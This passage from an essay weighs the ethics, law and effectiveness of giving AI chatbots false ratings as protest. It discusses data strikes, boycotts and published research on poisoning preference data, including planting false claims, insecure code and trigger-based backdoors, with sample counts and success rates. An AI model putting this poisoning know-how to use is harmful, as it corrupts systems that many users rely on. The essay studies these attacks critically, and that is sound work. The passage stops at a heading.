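A defender may admit the lie but deny that it wrongs anyone. The classic version of this argument comes from the Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant, who attacked the view that one must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. In *On Political Reactions* (1797), he argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

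Kant replied the same year, in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He argued that truthfulness, in statements one cannot avoid making, is a duty to everyone, whatever the consequences. In his view, even a lie that hurts no particular person wrongs humanity in general, because it weakens the trust in declarations on which all contracts and rights depend. Few readers have accepted his conclusion that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. The qualification about unavoidable statements is more useful here, because the hard case is a person forced to answer, and users are not forced to give feedback.

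Constant's principle helps the protester less than it seems to. The vendor has no right to know what a user thinks of an answer, so the user may keep quiet. To justify misleading the vendor, the protester also needs the second half of the principle, about truths that harm others. Protesters who believe that better chatbots destroy livelihoods might argue that an honest rating contributes to that harm. But the murderer in Constant's example needs one particular answer and will kill if he gets it, whereas the vendor has many other ratings and will release its model with or without this one. Even if honest ratings are harmful, the protester can withhold them by staying silent, without lying.

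The philosopher Sissela Bok offers a more usable standard in *Lying* (1978). She rejects Kant's absolute ban but starts from a presumption against lying, so anyone considering a lie must first look for a truthful alternative. In her chapter on lying to enemies, she accepts that people may use deception to defend themselves against a threat when they would be justified in using force. Two of her warnings apply well to protest. People are quick to decide that someone is an enemy, and lies aimed at enemies tend to reach others and damage trust more widely.

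Bok also asks whether the liar could defend the practice in public to reasonable people, including those deceived. A lone saboteur has trouble with this test because the sabotage depends on secrecy, and with her first test because there are plenty of truthful alternatives. A group that publicly announces a campaign of false ratings does better on the public test, since the vendor then knows that some of its feedback is hostile, but it still has no good answer to the first. Bok's warning about trust also applies, because a vendor that expects sabotage may discount all low ratings, including sincere complaints from people the model serves badly.

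### Misleading data as a tool of the weak

The most developed defence of feeding false data to powerful companies is *Obfuscation* (2015), by the media scholar Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum developed with Daniel Howe. It sends a search engine a stream of invented queries so that the company cannot easily tell which searches reflect the user's interests.

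Brunton and Nissenbaum's case for obfuscation rests on an imbalance of power and knowledge. Companies know a great deal about individuals, who know little about what the companies collect or how they will use it. Individuals often cannot refuse without giving up services that everyday life requires. They can use obfuscation even if they cannot change the law, build their own tools or disappear. Brunton and Nissenbaum compare it with James Scott's "weapons of the weak" and do not claim that it can replace better laws.

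They take up four objections. They answer the charge of dishonesty by saying that it matters what the deception is for, whether the other side is entitled to the truth, and whether gentler means exist. The second objection is that obfuscation is wasteful. They reply that invented queries use very little bandwidth compared with video and pictures, and that nothing is wasted if the purpose is good. The third is that obfuscators are free riders, who enjoy a service funded by other people's data. They respond that a free tool anyone can use gives nobody an unfair advantage, and that companies have no automatic claim to the profits of surveillance. The last objection is that false data pollutes a shared resource. They argue that anyone who calls this pollution has to show that the resource is worth keeping pure. A database that serves the public has a stronger claim to that protection than one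 that only helps a company target advertisements.

The answers about waste and free riding hold up well enough when applied to false ratings, but the other two are harder to apply. A chatbot that answers medical and legal questions for the public is a better candidate for protection than an advertising profile, so the pollution objection is stronger here. The reply about dishonesty depends on there being no gentler means. TrackMeNot's users cannot search without telling the search engine what they want to know, so noise is one of the few protections they have, whereas chatbot users can withhold ratings and still use the chatbot.

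AdNauseam, another tool that Nissenbaum helped to make, is more like false feedback. It hides advertisements from the user while clicking on all of them in the background, which obscures the user's profile and gives advertisers false signs of interest. It is also partly a protest. But a thumbs-down on a good answer doesn't conceal anything about the user, as AdNauseam's clicks do. Brunton and Nissenbaum's argument therefore strongly supports giving a chatbot invented personal details, but only weakly supports misreporting the quality of its answers.

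### The law

A false rating is most likely to matter as a breach of contract. It is uncertain whether the bans on interference cover it. Anthropic's consumer terms also have broader bans on using the service to deceive any person and on conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm. The company would usually respond by closing the account. OpenAI, for example, may suspend anyone whose use could cause harm to the company or its users. To win damages, a company would have to prove a loss, which is hard when there are only a few ratings. Anthropic's terms make individual users responsible for losses arising from their feedback, though consumer law may limit such a clause in some places. OpenAI requires a comparable promise only from businesses.

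Organised campaigns run more risk. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 prohibits coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, which bans using the company's products to plant material of disguised origin in the sources AI systems draw answers from. This ban concerns retrieval, not user ratings.

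In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send information to a computer and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Read literally, that could include corrupting a set of ratings. A defendant would argue that the vendor invited the ratings and was free to ignore them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see, but that ruling narrowed a different part of the Act and left the rule on damage in place.

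A federal appeals court applied that rule to a protest in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011). During a dispute over a worker's dismissal, a union organised thousands of calls and emails that overloaded a house-building company's phone and email systems. The court allowed the company's claim for damage to go ahead. The harm in that case came from the number of messages, and it is unclear whether a modest number of false ones would count as damage.

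British law is, if anything, broader. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data. A defendant would naturally argue, again, that the vendor asks for feedback, but the High Court rejected a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006). A teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that someone with an email address consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue the same about ratings sent to spoil a model.

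No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted for giving an AI model false ratings. Such a case would be hard to bring, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the user did not mean the rating and that it impaired something.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make them resilient against outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data. Article 15 does not make it an offence for a user to submit a false rating. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, though the Act has separate cybersecurity rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

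## The case for other means: withholding data or giving it to a rival

Someone who resents an AI company can pressure it without lying. They can withhold data, give data to a competitor or stop being a customer. *Data Leverage*, by Vincent and colleagues, contains the fullest comparison of these options. It defines data leverage as the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. A group uses this power by damaging the company's technology, improving a competitor's, or threatening to do either.

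People can do this by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), by data poisoning, which includes false ratings, or by giving data to a competitor they prefer, which the researchers call conscious data contribution. Vincent and colleagues see a use for all three, but rate poisoning as the hardest to carry out and the most troubling ethically:

| | Data strike | Data poisoning | Conscious data contribution |
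|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers to entry | Moderate: it is hard to give up a useful service, and strikers get worse results themselves | Higher: it can take time, internet capacity, technical skill and coordination | Lower: people can keep using the old service |
| Legal and ethical problems | Fewer: deletion depends on privacy law, and damaging the technology may be undesirable | More: it is deceptive, may be illegal and can damage technology that helps others | Some: it may improve a harmful technology or expose other people's private information |
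| Likely impact | Moderate: a small group achieves little, a large one a great deal | Moderate: a small group can achieve a great deal, but the company may catch it | Moderate: a small group can help a rival a lot, but extra contributors add less and less |

The first row doesn't fit false ratings well, because anyone can press a thumbs-down without the special software needed to alter images so that they mislead a model. The case against false ratings therefore depends on the other two rows. On ethics, the researchers point out that poisoning harms a company by making its service worse for other users. For example, someone who lies on a dating site may protect their own privacy but give other members worse matches.

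### If the vendor catches the poison

A company that detects poisoned data can delete it. The poisoning then has the same effect on the model as a data strike, in which users contribute nothing.

Giving false feedback is riskier than staying silent, even if it seems to be at least as effective. The saboteur could lose their account and, if they had opted out of training, may release whole conversations to the vendor. Vincent and colleagues also expect a constant arms race, because companies have so much to gain from detecting poison, so a trick that works this year may fail next year. Withholding ratings avoids this problem because no filter can recover a rating that nobody gave.

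The researchers do see a use for poisoning in bargaining. A group could spoil some data and offer the "antidote" in return for a concession. With ratings, the antidote might be a list of the false ones. But the list would help the vendor most before training, since afterwards the vendor might have to retrain the model to remove the false ratings' effect.

### What a strike would cost

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system, using a million star ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each run they removed the ratings of a random group of users, retrained the system, and measured how many of the films people had rated four stars or more still came near the top of their personal lists. Strikers kept using the system as guests, so they saw films ranked by average rating. Boycotters left altogether, so the system scored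 zero for them.

With everyone's data, the system found 77.4 per cent of the well-liked films. A boycott by 30 per cent of users reduced this to 53.9 per cent, while a strike by the same share reduced it only to 76.7 per cent. Nearly all the boycott's damage came from the missing users, since losing 30 per cent of them would by itself lower the figure to about 54 per cent.

The strike did more damage than the small drop suggests. A list with no personalisation still scored about 76 per cent, so the strike removed half of what personalisation had added. However, much of that loss fell on the strikers. For everyone else, the strike removed about 25 per cent of the benefit of personalisation. In a second collection with 20 times as many ratings, it removed only 4 per cent, and 77 per cent of users had to strike to match the damage in the smaller collection. This is probably because the remaining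 users' ratings in a large collection already contain most of the same patterns.

Thirty per cent is also a lot of people, about 55 million for Netflix according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Somebody would have to organise them, and *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) proposes an institution that represents users and coordinates their withdrawal from a company's services.

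Groups with distinctive tastes can have a more concentrated effect. When half of the women in the smaller collection went on strike, recommendations became 0.38 per cent worse for the other women and 0.09 per cent worse for the men. When half of the under-18s did so, the effect on other under-18s was nine times as large as on everyone else. But a strike by artists slightly improved recommendations for other artists. Organisers also face an awkward choice, because the most damaging strikes may mainly hurt people like the strikers. Speakers of a minority language who stopped rating a chatbot's answers could face the same problem.

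### Why the same data helps a small rival

Small strikes achieve little because of diminishing returns: the more data a company has, the less each additional piece improves its model. The invented formula from the discussion of unpaid work, in which every doubling of the number of ratings is worth $1 million, shows what follows. Suppose that users withdraw 10 million of a vendor's 100 million ratings. The vendor loses

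$1 million × log₂(100/90) ≈ $152,000

If users instead give 10 million ratings to a rival that has only 1 million, the rival gains

$1 million × log₂(11/1) ≈ $3.46 million

The gain to the rival is about 23 times the loss to the vendor. Users do not have to delete anything, because two companies can train on the same data.

Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, tested the idea with two imaginary firms. Large Co. had a full dataset, and Small Co. received between 1 and 50 per cent of it. The researchers trained models for both firms on four tasks: predicting film ratings, predicting which images users of the website Pinterest would interact with, recognising objects in pictures, and detecting abusive comments. They then calculated how far Small Co. had caught up:

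(Small Co.'s score − baseline) / (Large Co.'s score − baseline)

The baseline is the score of a crude method with little or no data. If the baseline is 50 per cent, and Large Co. scores 100 per cent and Small Co. 70 per cent, then Small Co. has come 40 per cent of the way from the baseline to Large Co.'s score.

With 5 per cent of users or data, Small Co. closed at least half of the gap in all four tasks. With 20 per cent, it closed at least 80 per cent. Having contributors also delete their data from Large Co. made little difference, closing the gap by at most another five percentage points when 30 per cent took part.

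For the film and Pinterest tasks, these figures describe only people who had given Small Co. their data. Everyone else got generic recommendations until they contributed. The researchers also chose models that were cheap to train, and they acknowledge that a small company may not be able to afford an expensive one. This matters for chatbots because a rival needs a capable model before ratings of its answers are worth much.

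Conscious data contribution makes no sense for someone who opposes all commercial AI, since it improves another company's AI. Vincent and Hecht accept that it cannot be used against technology that people consider harmful in itself, and suggest regulation instead, perhaps combined with strikes. Another option is to give up the technology entirely, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) urged the public to do in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He argued that the leading AI companies were taking grave risks without public consent.

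### Stack Overflow

Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tried something close to a data strike in May 2024, after the site agreed to let OpenAI use its content to improve OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, the protesters' main complaint was that the people who wrote the answers had not consented. Some deleted their answers, while others altered them, which is closer to poisoning.

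Stack Overflow reversed the changes and suspended accounts. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) describes a user who received a seven-day ban for changing his top-rated answers. The moderators held that posts belonged to a collective work and that users could delete them only in exceptional cases. Bilic Arar reported in *Do not delete* that the company also objected to the disruption.

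The protesters could keep little from OpenAI because the site controlled the copies of their answers. They could still have stopped writing new answers, which no moderator can reverse. Deleting old answers also hurt programmers who were looking for help. Vincent and colleagues had warned about this kind of harm, and thought strikes and poisoning would very likely do far more harm than good in shared resources such as Wikipedia.

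### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign asks people to stop using ChatGPT. Dozens of young, left-leaning activists started it in late January 2026, according to the news site Attack of the Fanboy. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Donald Trump and to political funds linked to the technology industry. They also wanted the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only after verifying that OpenAI had met these demands. The campaign therefore had a clear demand and a condition for stopping, which a lone saboteur lacks.

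It grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, which Anthropic had declined to do on the terms offered. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that the number of Americans removing the app rose by 295 per cent on 28 February compared with the day before. Claude also overtook ChatGPT in US downloads. Unless they opted out of training, people who switched were giving a competitor data, whether or not they thought of it that way.

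The loss was small compared with OpenAI's size. QuitGPT counted about 2.5 million pledges to unsubscribe, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. That is roughly 0.25 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimated that losing 10 million users would cost the company about $10 million a month, because few users pay. Over a year, that would be 0.4 per cent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for.

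*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported that in June the campaign was still urging people to delete the app. By the organisers' own rule, OpenAI had not yet met their demands. Attack of the Fanboy also reported the sociologist Dana Fisher's view that this kind of consumer action could work, although a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company.

Supporters and some observers disagree about how inconvenient a boycott is. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, quoted in the forum post *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, argued that switching takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are at least as good. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called leaving a real inconvenience, since many people have built ChatGPT into their work and private lives.

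### Refusing to rate

A user who stops rating answers can keep using the chatbot. Vincent and colleagues describe a similar partial strike, in which an Amazon customer continues to buy products but stops reviewing them. Withholding ratings is honest and the vendors' terms allow it, but it has very little effect on the model.

In the earlier example, 100 users compare two answers and 75 prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 1.10. Suppose 20 of them join a protest, 15 who prefer A and five who prefer B. If the protesters stay silent, A wins by 60 votes to 20 and the gap is still 1.10. The vendor only knows the result less precisely, as the standard error of A's share rises from about 4.3 to 4.8 percentage points. If all 20 vote for the answer they think is worse, A wins by only 65 to 35, and the gap falls to 0.62.

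When users refuse to rate, the vendor loses some precision, which it can restore by collecting more ratings from other users or paying annotators. Written comments are harder to replace, because they can contain information about what a particular user needed. Withholding a rating can also count as negative feedback, as in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which treated a missing heart as a negative example.

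Defenders of sabotage can reasonably argue that withholding data is too weak against a company with plenty of it. Meta had more daily traffic from its chatbot characters than it could train on, and the film simulations suggest that strikes become less effective as datasets grow. But plentiful honest ratings also dilute false ones. A boycott is another honest alternative, and it cuts revenue as well as data. In the simulations, losing 30 per cent of users did far more damage than losing only their data. Persuading that many people to leave is difficult, though, and QuitGPT's pledges came to less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's users.

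Refusing to give ratings can also backfire if only dissatisfied users do it. The remaining ratings would then come mostly from people who like the answers, and training would push the model further towards their tastes. Critics who want the model to change have more to gain from rating its bad answers honestly.

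## How much false feedback it takes to change a model

Protesters who want to make a chatbot worse at everything have to supply a large share of the ratings it learns from. Planting a single false claim may take only a few hundred ratings. But in the most relevant experiment, planted claims showed up mainly in multiple-choice tests and rarely in ordinary answers.

### False ratings scattered at random

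Suppose that 80 per cent of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that 5 per cent of all ratings, scattered at random, are the opposite of what the rater thinks. A loses some votes from people who prefer it and gains a few from people who really prefer B:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

Under the preference formula, a share of 80 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and a share of 77 per cent to a gap of 1.21. The gap shrinks by about an eighth, but A still wins. More generally, if p is the honest share for A and e is the share of flipped ratings, the vendor observes

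½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The factor (1 − 2e), where e is the share of ratings that are flipped, moves every preference towards an even split. The order reverses only when more than half of the ratings are flipped, because the factor is then negative.

| Ratings flipped | Observed share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 5% | 77% | 1.21 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
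| 30% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

The table assumes that saboteurs reverse their own opinions, so one who prefers B votes for A. They do more damage if they all vote for B, the answer that most people consider worse. A's lead then disappears once they cast 37.5 per cent of the ratings, which is still a very large share.

Marking everything down is less effective still. Suppose honest users give A a thumbs-up 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent of the time. If saboteurs supply 5 per cent of the ratings, all of them thumbs-down, the figures fall to 76 and 47.5 per cent. If they supply half, the figures are 40 and 25 per cent. A stays ahead as long as any honest ratings remain, because the saboteurs reduce both figures in the same proportion. The reward model would predict lower ratings for every answer, but preference training generally favours answers that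 score better than the alternatives, so a drop common to all of them has little effect.

The effect of a narrower gap depends on how hard the vendor trains. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If a model starts out writing A and B equally often and β = 1, training on honest ratings makes it write A 80 per cent of the time, and the flipped ratings lower this to 77 per cent. With β = 0.1, it writes A more than 99.99 per cent of the time in both cases, so the sabotage would have no noticeable effect.

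### Measured damage

In experiments, model quality declines gradually as more labels are randomly flipped. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on about 20,000 comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. They then repeated the training with some labels reversed, and had another model judge the results against a version trained on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two were judged equally good.

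With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, the model still gave the better answer 45.9 per cent of the time. That fell to 41.7 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels reversed and 34.5 per cent with 30 per cent reversed. Two training methods designed for unreliable labels scored about 54 per cent at every level of false labels, slightly better than ordinary training on the original labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that DPO deteriorated quickly as the share of flipped preferences rose. The decline was steeper in a dataset where the preferred answers were much better than the rejected ones. This may be because flipped ratings shrink large reward gaps. Under the formula, if 99 per cent of honest raters prefer A, flipping 5 per cent of the ratings cuts the gap from 4.60 to 2.77, a loss of 40 per cent. A still ranks higher, but the reward model loses much of the distinction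 between an answer that is slightly better and one that is far better.

### Uneven sabotage and rare topics

The calculation assumes that false ratings fall evenly on all kinds of answers. If they follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it. Protesters who mark down only long answers, for example, would train it to score long answers lower.

Luo and colleagues tested this in simulations by tying the reversed labels to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They represented the true preference as a direction and measured the angle between it and the learned direction, which was about 9 degrees with correct labels. Averaged over the same range of reversal rates, random reversals increased the angle to 22 degrees, and reversals tied to the irrelevant feature increased it to 34 degrees.

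Honest ratings can have the same effect when they are skewed in one direction. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too early because it was trained on users' heart reactions.

The calculation also assumes that ratings are plentiful. Suppose only five people compare A and B. Even if all are honest, there is a 5.8 per cent chance that most will happen to choose B. Flipping 5 per cent of ratings at random raises that chance to 8.4 per cent. With 101 raters, the chance stays below one in a million even with the flipped ratings.

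A few determined people can change a model's answers much more easily on a rare topic. On a question about the grammar of a minority language, ten honest users might prefer answer A to answer B by eight to two. Seven protesters who vote for B would give it a majority of nine to eight, though their votes might be less than a millionth of all the ratings the vendor collects. Ratings on similar questions offer some protection, but less if the correct answer is specific to that language.

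These percentages are also shares of ratings, not of users. If ordinary users rated one message in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts, someone who rated every message would submit as many ratings as a thousand of them. If the vendor counted every rating equally, saboteurs who made up about 0.005 per cent of users could then account for 5 per cent of the ratings.

### Planting a false claim

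Hillel and colleagues tested whether a targeted attack could work for someone with only an ordinary user's access, who chooses prompts and ratings but doesn't write the answers. Their simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes made a false claim, then rated that claim up and the accurate answer down. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset, trained 7-billion-parameter models on the mixture, and then asked the models about the claim.

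In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The researchers trained the model on likes and dislikes using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. The model chose the false statement in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51 per cent afterwards, or 65 per cent in a stronger version of the attack. For false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, the figure rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. It started high because small models tend to make things up when asked about financial events.

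The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. A vendor that checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect of the false ones. With about 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. They suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones concern other matters and don't counteract them.

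This explains why targeted poisoning can succeed with 1 per cent of the ratings when random sabotage with 5 per cent has little effect. But the result probably overstates how well an attack would work on popular subjects. Many real users ask about the stock market, and their honest ratings would contradict the false claim.

### Results in ordinary answers

The multiple-choice figures overstate what a user would see. Each question about the invented animal offered two statements, so a model that guessed at random would choose the false one half of the time. A score of 51 per cent therefore shows only that the model had stopped choosing the true statement more often than the false one. The 65 per cent and 80.7 per cent results are better evidence that the attack planted a claim.

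The attack mostly failed on open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, of which 10, 30 or 40 per cent were poisoned. Asked openly about the animal or the financial news, the models gave the same kind of answer as before the attack, even after training on 2,000 false examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16 per cent of answers.

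The attacker's limited access seems to be the main reason. In a comparison test, the researchers put the question and the false answer about the animal directly into the training data, again as 10 per cent of 2,000 examples. The model then repeated the falsehood in 93 per cent of its answers to open questions and chose it in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions. So the training method could plant a false fact thoroughly, though an ordinary user's prompts and ratings could not do so with the same amount of false data.

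The results were different for insecure code, where the attacker rewarded programs that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. With the usual 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60 per cent of its answers to open programming tasks and chose it in 53 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that conflicts with what it knows. If so, a group trying to plant an invented scandal about a vendor would face the harder task.

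The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, they reported 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open answers. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11 per cent is far below 51 or 65.

The experiment also did not involve a commercial system's training. The researchers used GPT-5 only to check that a more capable model would also produce the false statements when prompted. They acknowledge that vendors may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. The study shows that one user's ratings can introduce a false claim into a model if the vendor trains directly on those ratings, but not that anyone has done this to ChatGPT or Claude.

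### Earlier studies with more powerful attackers

Researchers had poisoned preference data before, but they usually gave the attacker more access than a chatbot user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer with an attack they called RankPoison. Longer answers can make a commercial model more expensive to use. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group.

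| Study | What the attacker controlled | Share of false data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% to mislead the reward model; about 5% to change the chatbot | Harmful answers when the trigger was present |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels, chosen with a view of the whole dataset | 5% | Longer answers than the clean model's in 73% of cases |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and labels | 1 to 5% | Success in 18 of 24 attempts |

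Rando and Tramèr found that a reward model is easier to corrupt than the chatbot trained with it. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data reduced the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer of two answers from about 75 to 44 per cent on prompts with the trigger. To change the chatbot as well, the attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the data, or 3 per cent for an attack limited to one topic, such as murder. The attacker cannot label the new answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning, so a weak effect on the reward model can fade. Rando and Tramèr called this kind of training "surprisingly robust" to their attack.

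Their attack would also have been useless for general sabotage. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model remained as accurate as before, even with 10 per cent of the data poisoned. The chatbot's answers to such prompts also stayed harmless. This suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not a protester who wants every user to notice a decline.

Wang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by seeing the dataset. They searched 330,000 comparisons for pairs where flipping the label would reward longer answers without much harm to safety. The poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one in 73 per cent of cases. When they instead flipped random pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, the figure was 57 per cent. Chatbot users cannot search a company's stored ratings like this.

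The original labels marked which answer was safer, so reversing them also rewarded unsafe answers. Flipping randomly picked labels raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4 per cent to 13.7 per cent, while flipping carefully chosen ones raised it to 9.9 per cent. Yet the reward model trained on the random flips still picked the safer answer about 69.9 per cent of the time, as often as the one trained on the original labels.

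This result limits what the simple voting calculation can show, because a reward model can rank answers as accurately as before while the chatbot trained with it becomes less safe. The flips in this experiment were not spread evenly but all favoured longer answers. Protesters who give false ratings without a plan could accidentally cause similar side effects.

Baumgärtner and colleagues gave their attacker the most control over content. They added new answers that mentioned a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively, and labelled those answers as preferred. They added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset and 2,000 to another. In most attempts to plant praise, the final model mentioned the subject favourably in at least 95 per cent of its answers, even where it was irrelevant. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five of the 12 attempts it appeared in 3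 per cent of answers or fewer.

A protest group that wants a chatbot to criticise its own maker would be attempting this harder version, with less access. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably fail unless the chatbot, before the attack, already mentioned the target in more than about 5 per cent of its answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so false ratings can do very little to reinforce an accusation the model almost never makes.

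### Newer results from 2026

More recent work confirms that the training method makes a large difference. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped the preferred and rejected answers in comparisons that contained a trigger phrase. With DPO, flipping 2 per cent of the comparisons made a 1.7-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests every time the phrase appeared. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, flipping even 5 per cent had no meaningful effect by itself.

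Poisoning the ratings did have an effect when the attacker had also poisoned the example answers used in the earlier fine-tuning stage. Poisoning only those examples failed too, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues therefore warn that testing each stage separately can make a model look safer than it is. The finding is discouraging for someone who only rates answers, because poisoned ratings alone did not succeed against a reward model, and ordinary raters do not write the fine-tuning examples.

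This partly conflicts with the older result, in which poisoning 5 per cent of the data was enough to change the chatbot. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the fine-tuning data, which might explain the difference, but they said their attack worked when that data was clean. The two studies used different models and settings, so the threshold for a reward model remains uncertain.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in the wider research. One theoretical analysis found that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a large number of them. Newer attacks flip a small subset of existing labels, chosen to push the model towards a particular goal. A small subset can be enough because the attacker chooses which labels to flip, whereas an ordinary user can falsify only their own.

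### Why 250 documents are not 250 ratings

Research on web text has produced a much smaller figure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

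A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. This contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

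Planting a hidden trigger is very different from making a model worse in general. The researchers designed the attack so that the poisoned models wrote gibberish only when the trigger phrase appeared. Ordinary documents almost never contain such a phrase, so adding more of them does little to weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. If an attacker wanted the model to write gibberish all the time, every ordinary sentence in the training text would counteract the attack.

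The backdoor may also fade. A similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor planted in pretraining text could survive clean later training in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

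The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over to ratings, because a document gives the attacker much more control. The attacker could choose all the text in the poisoned documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learned by predicting that text directly. A rating adds only a judgement of something the model has already written. This made a large difference in the tests with the invented animal, where 200 examples with answers written by the attacker changed nearly all of the model's open answers, but 200 examples based on an ordinary user's prompts and ratings did not.

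Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attacker needed. But here too the attacker chose the answers in the poisoned examples, and the study did not test ratings.

For ratings, the evidence is divided on whether the number or the share of false ones matters more. The experiments with false financial news suggest that the number matters more, since 100 poisoned examples remained effective among 10,000 clean ones. Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion for reinforcement learning with a reward model. They found that training twice on data with 3 per cent poison had a weaker effect than training once on data with 5 per cent, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. This evidence is thin, because repeating examples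 is not the same as adding new ones. If the share matters more, a vendor with many honest ratings is much harder to sabotage than one with few. If the number matters more, a large vendor's only advantage is that more honest users may rate answers on the same subject.

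## How many users must act together

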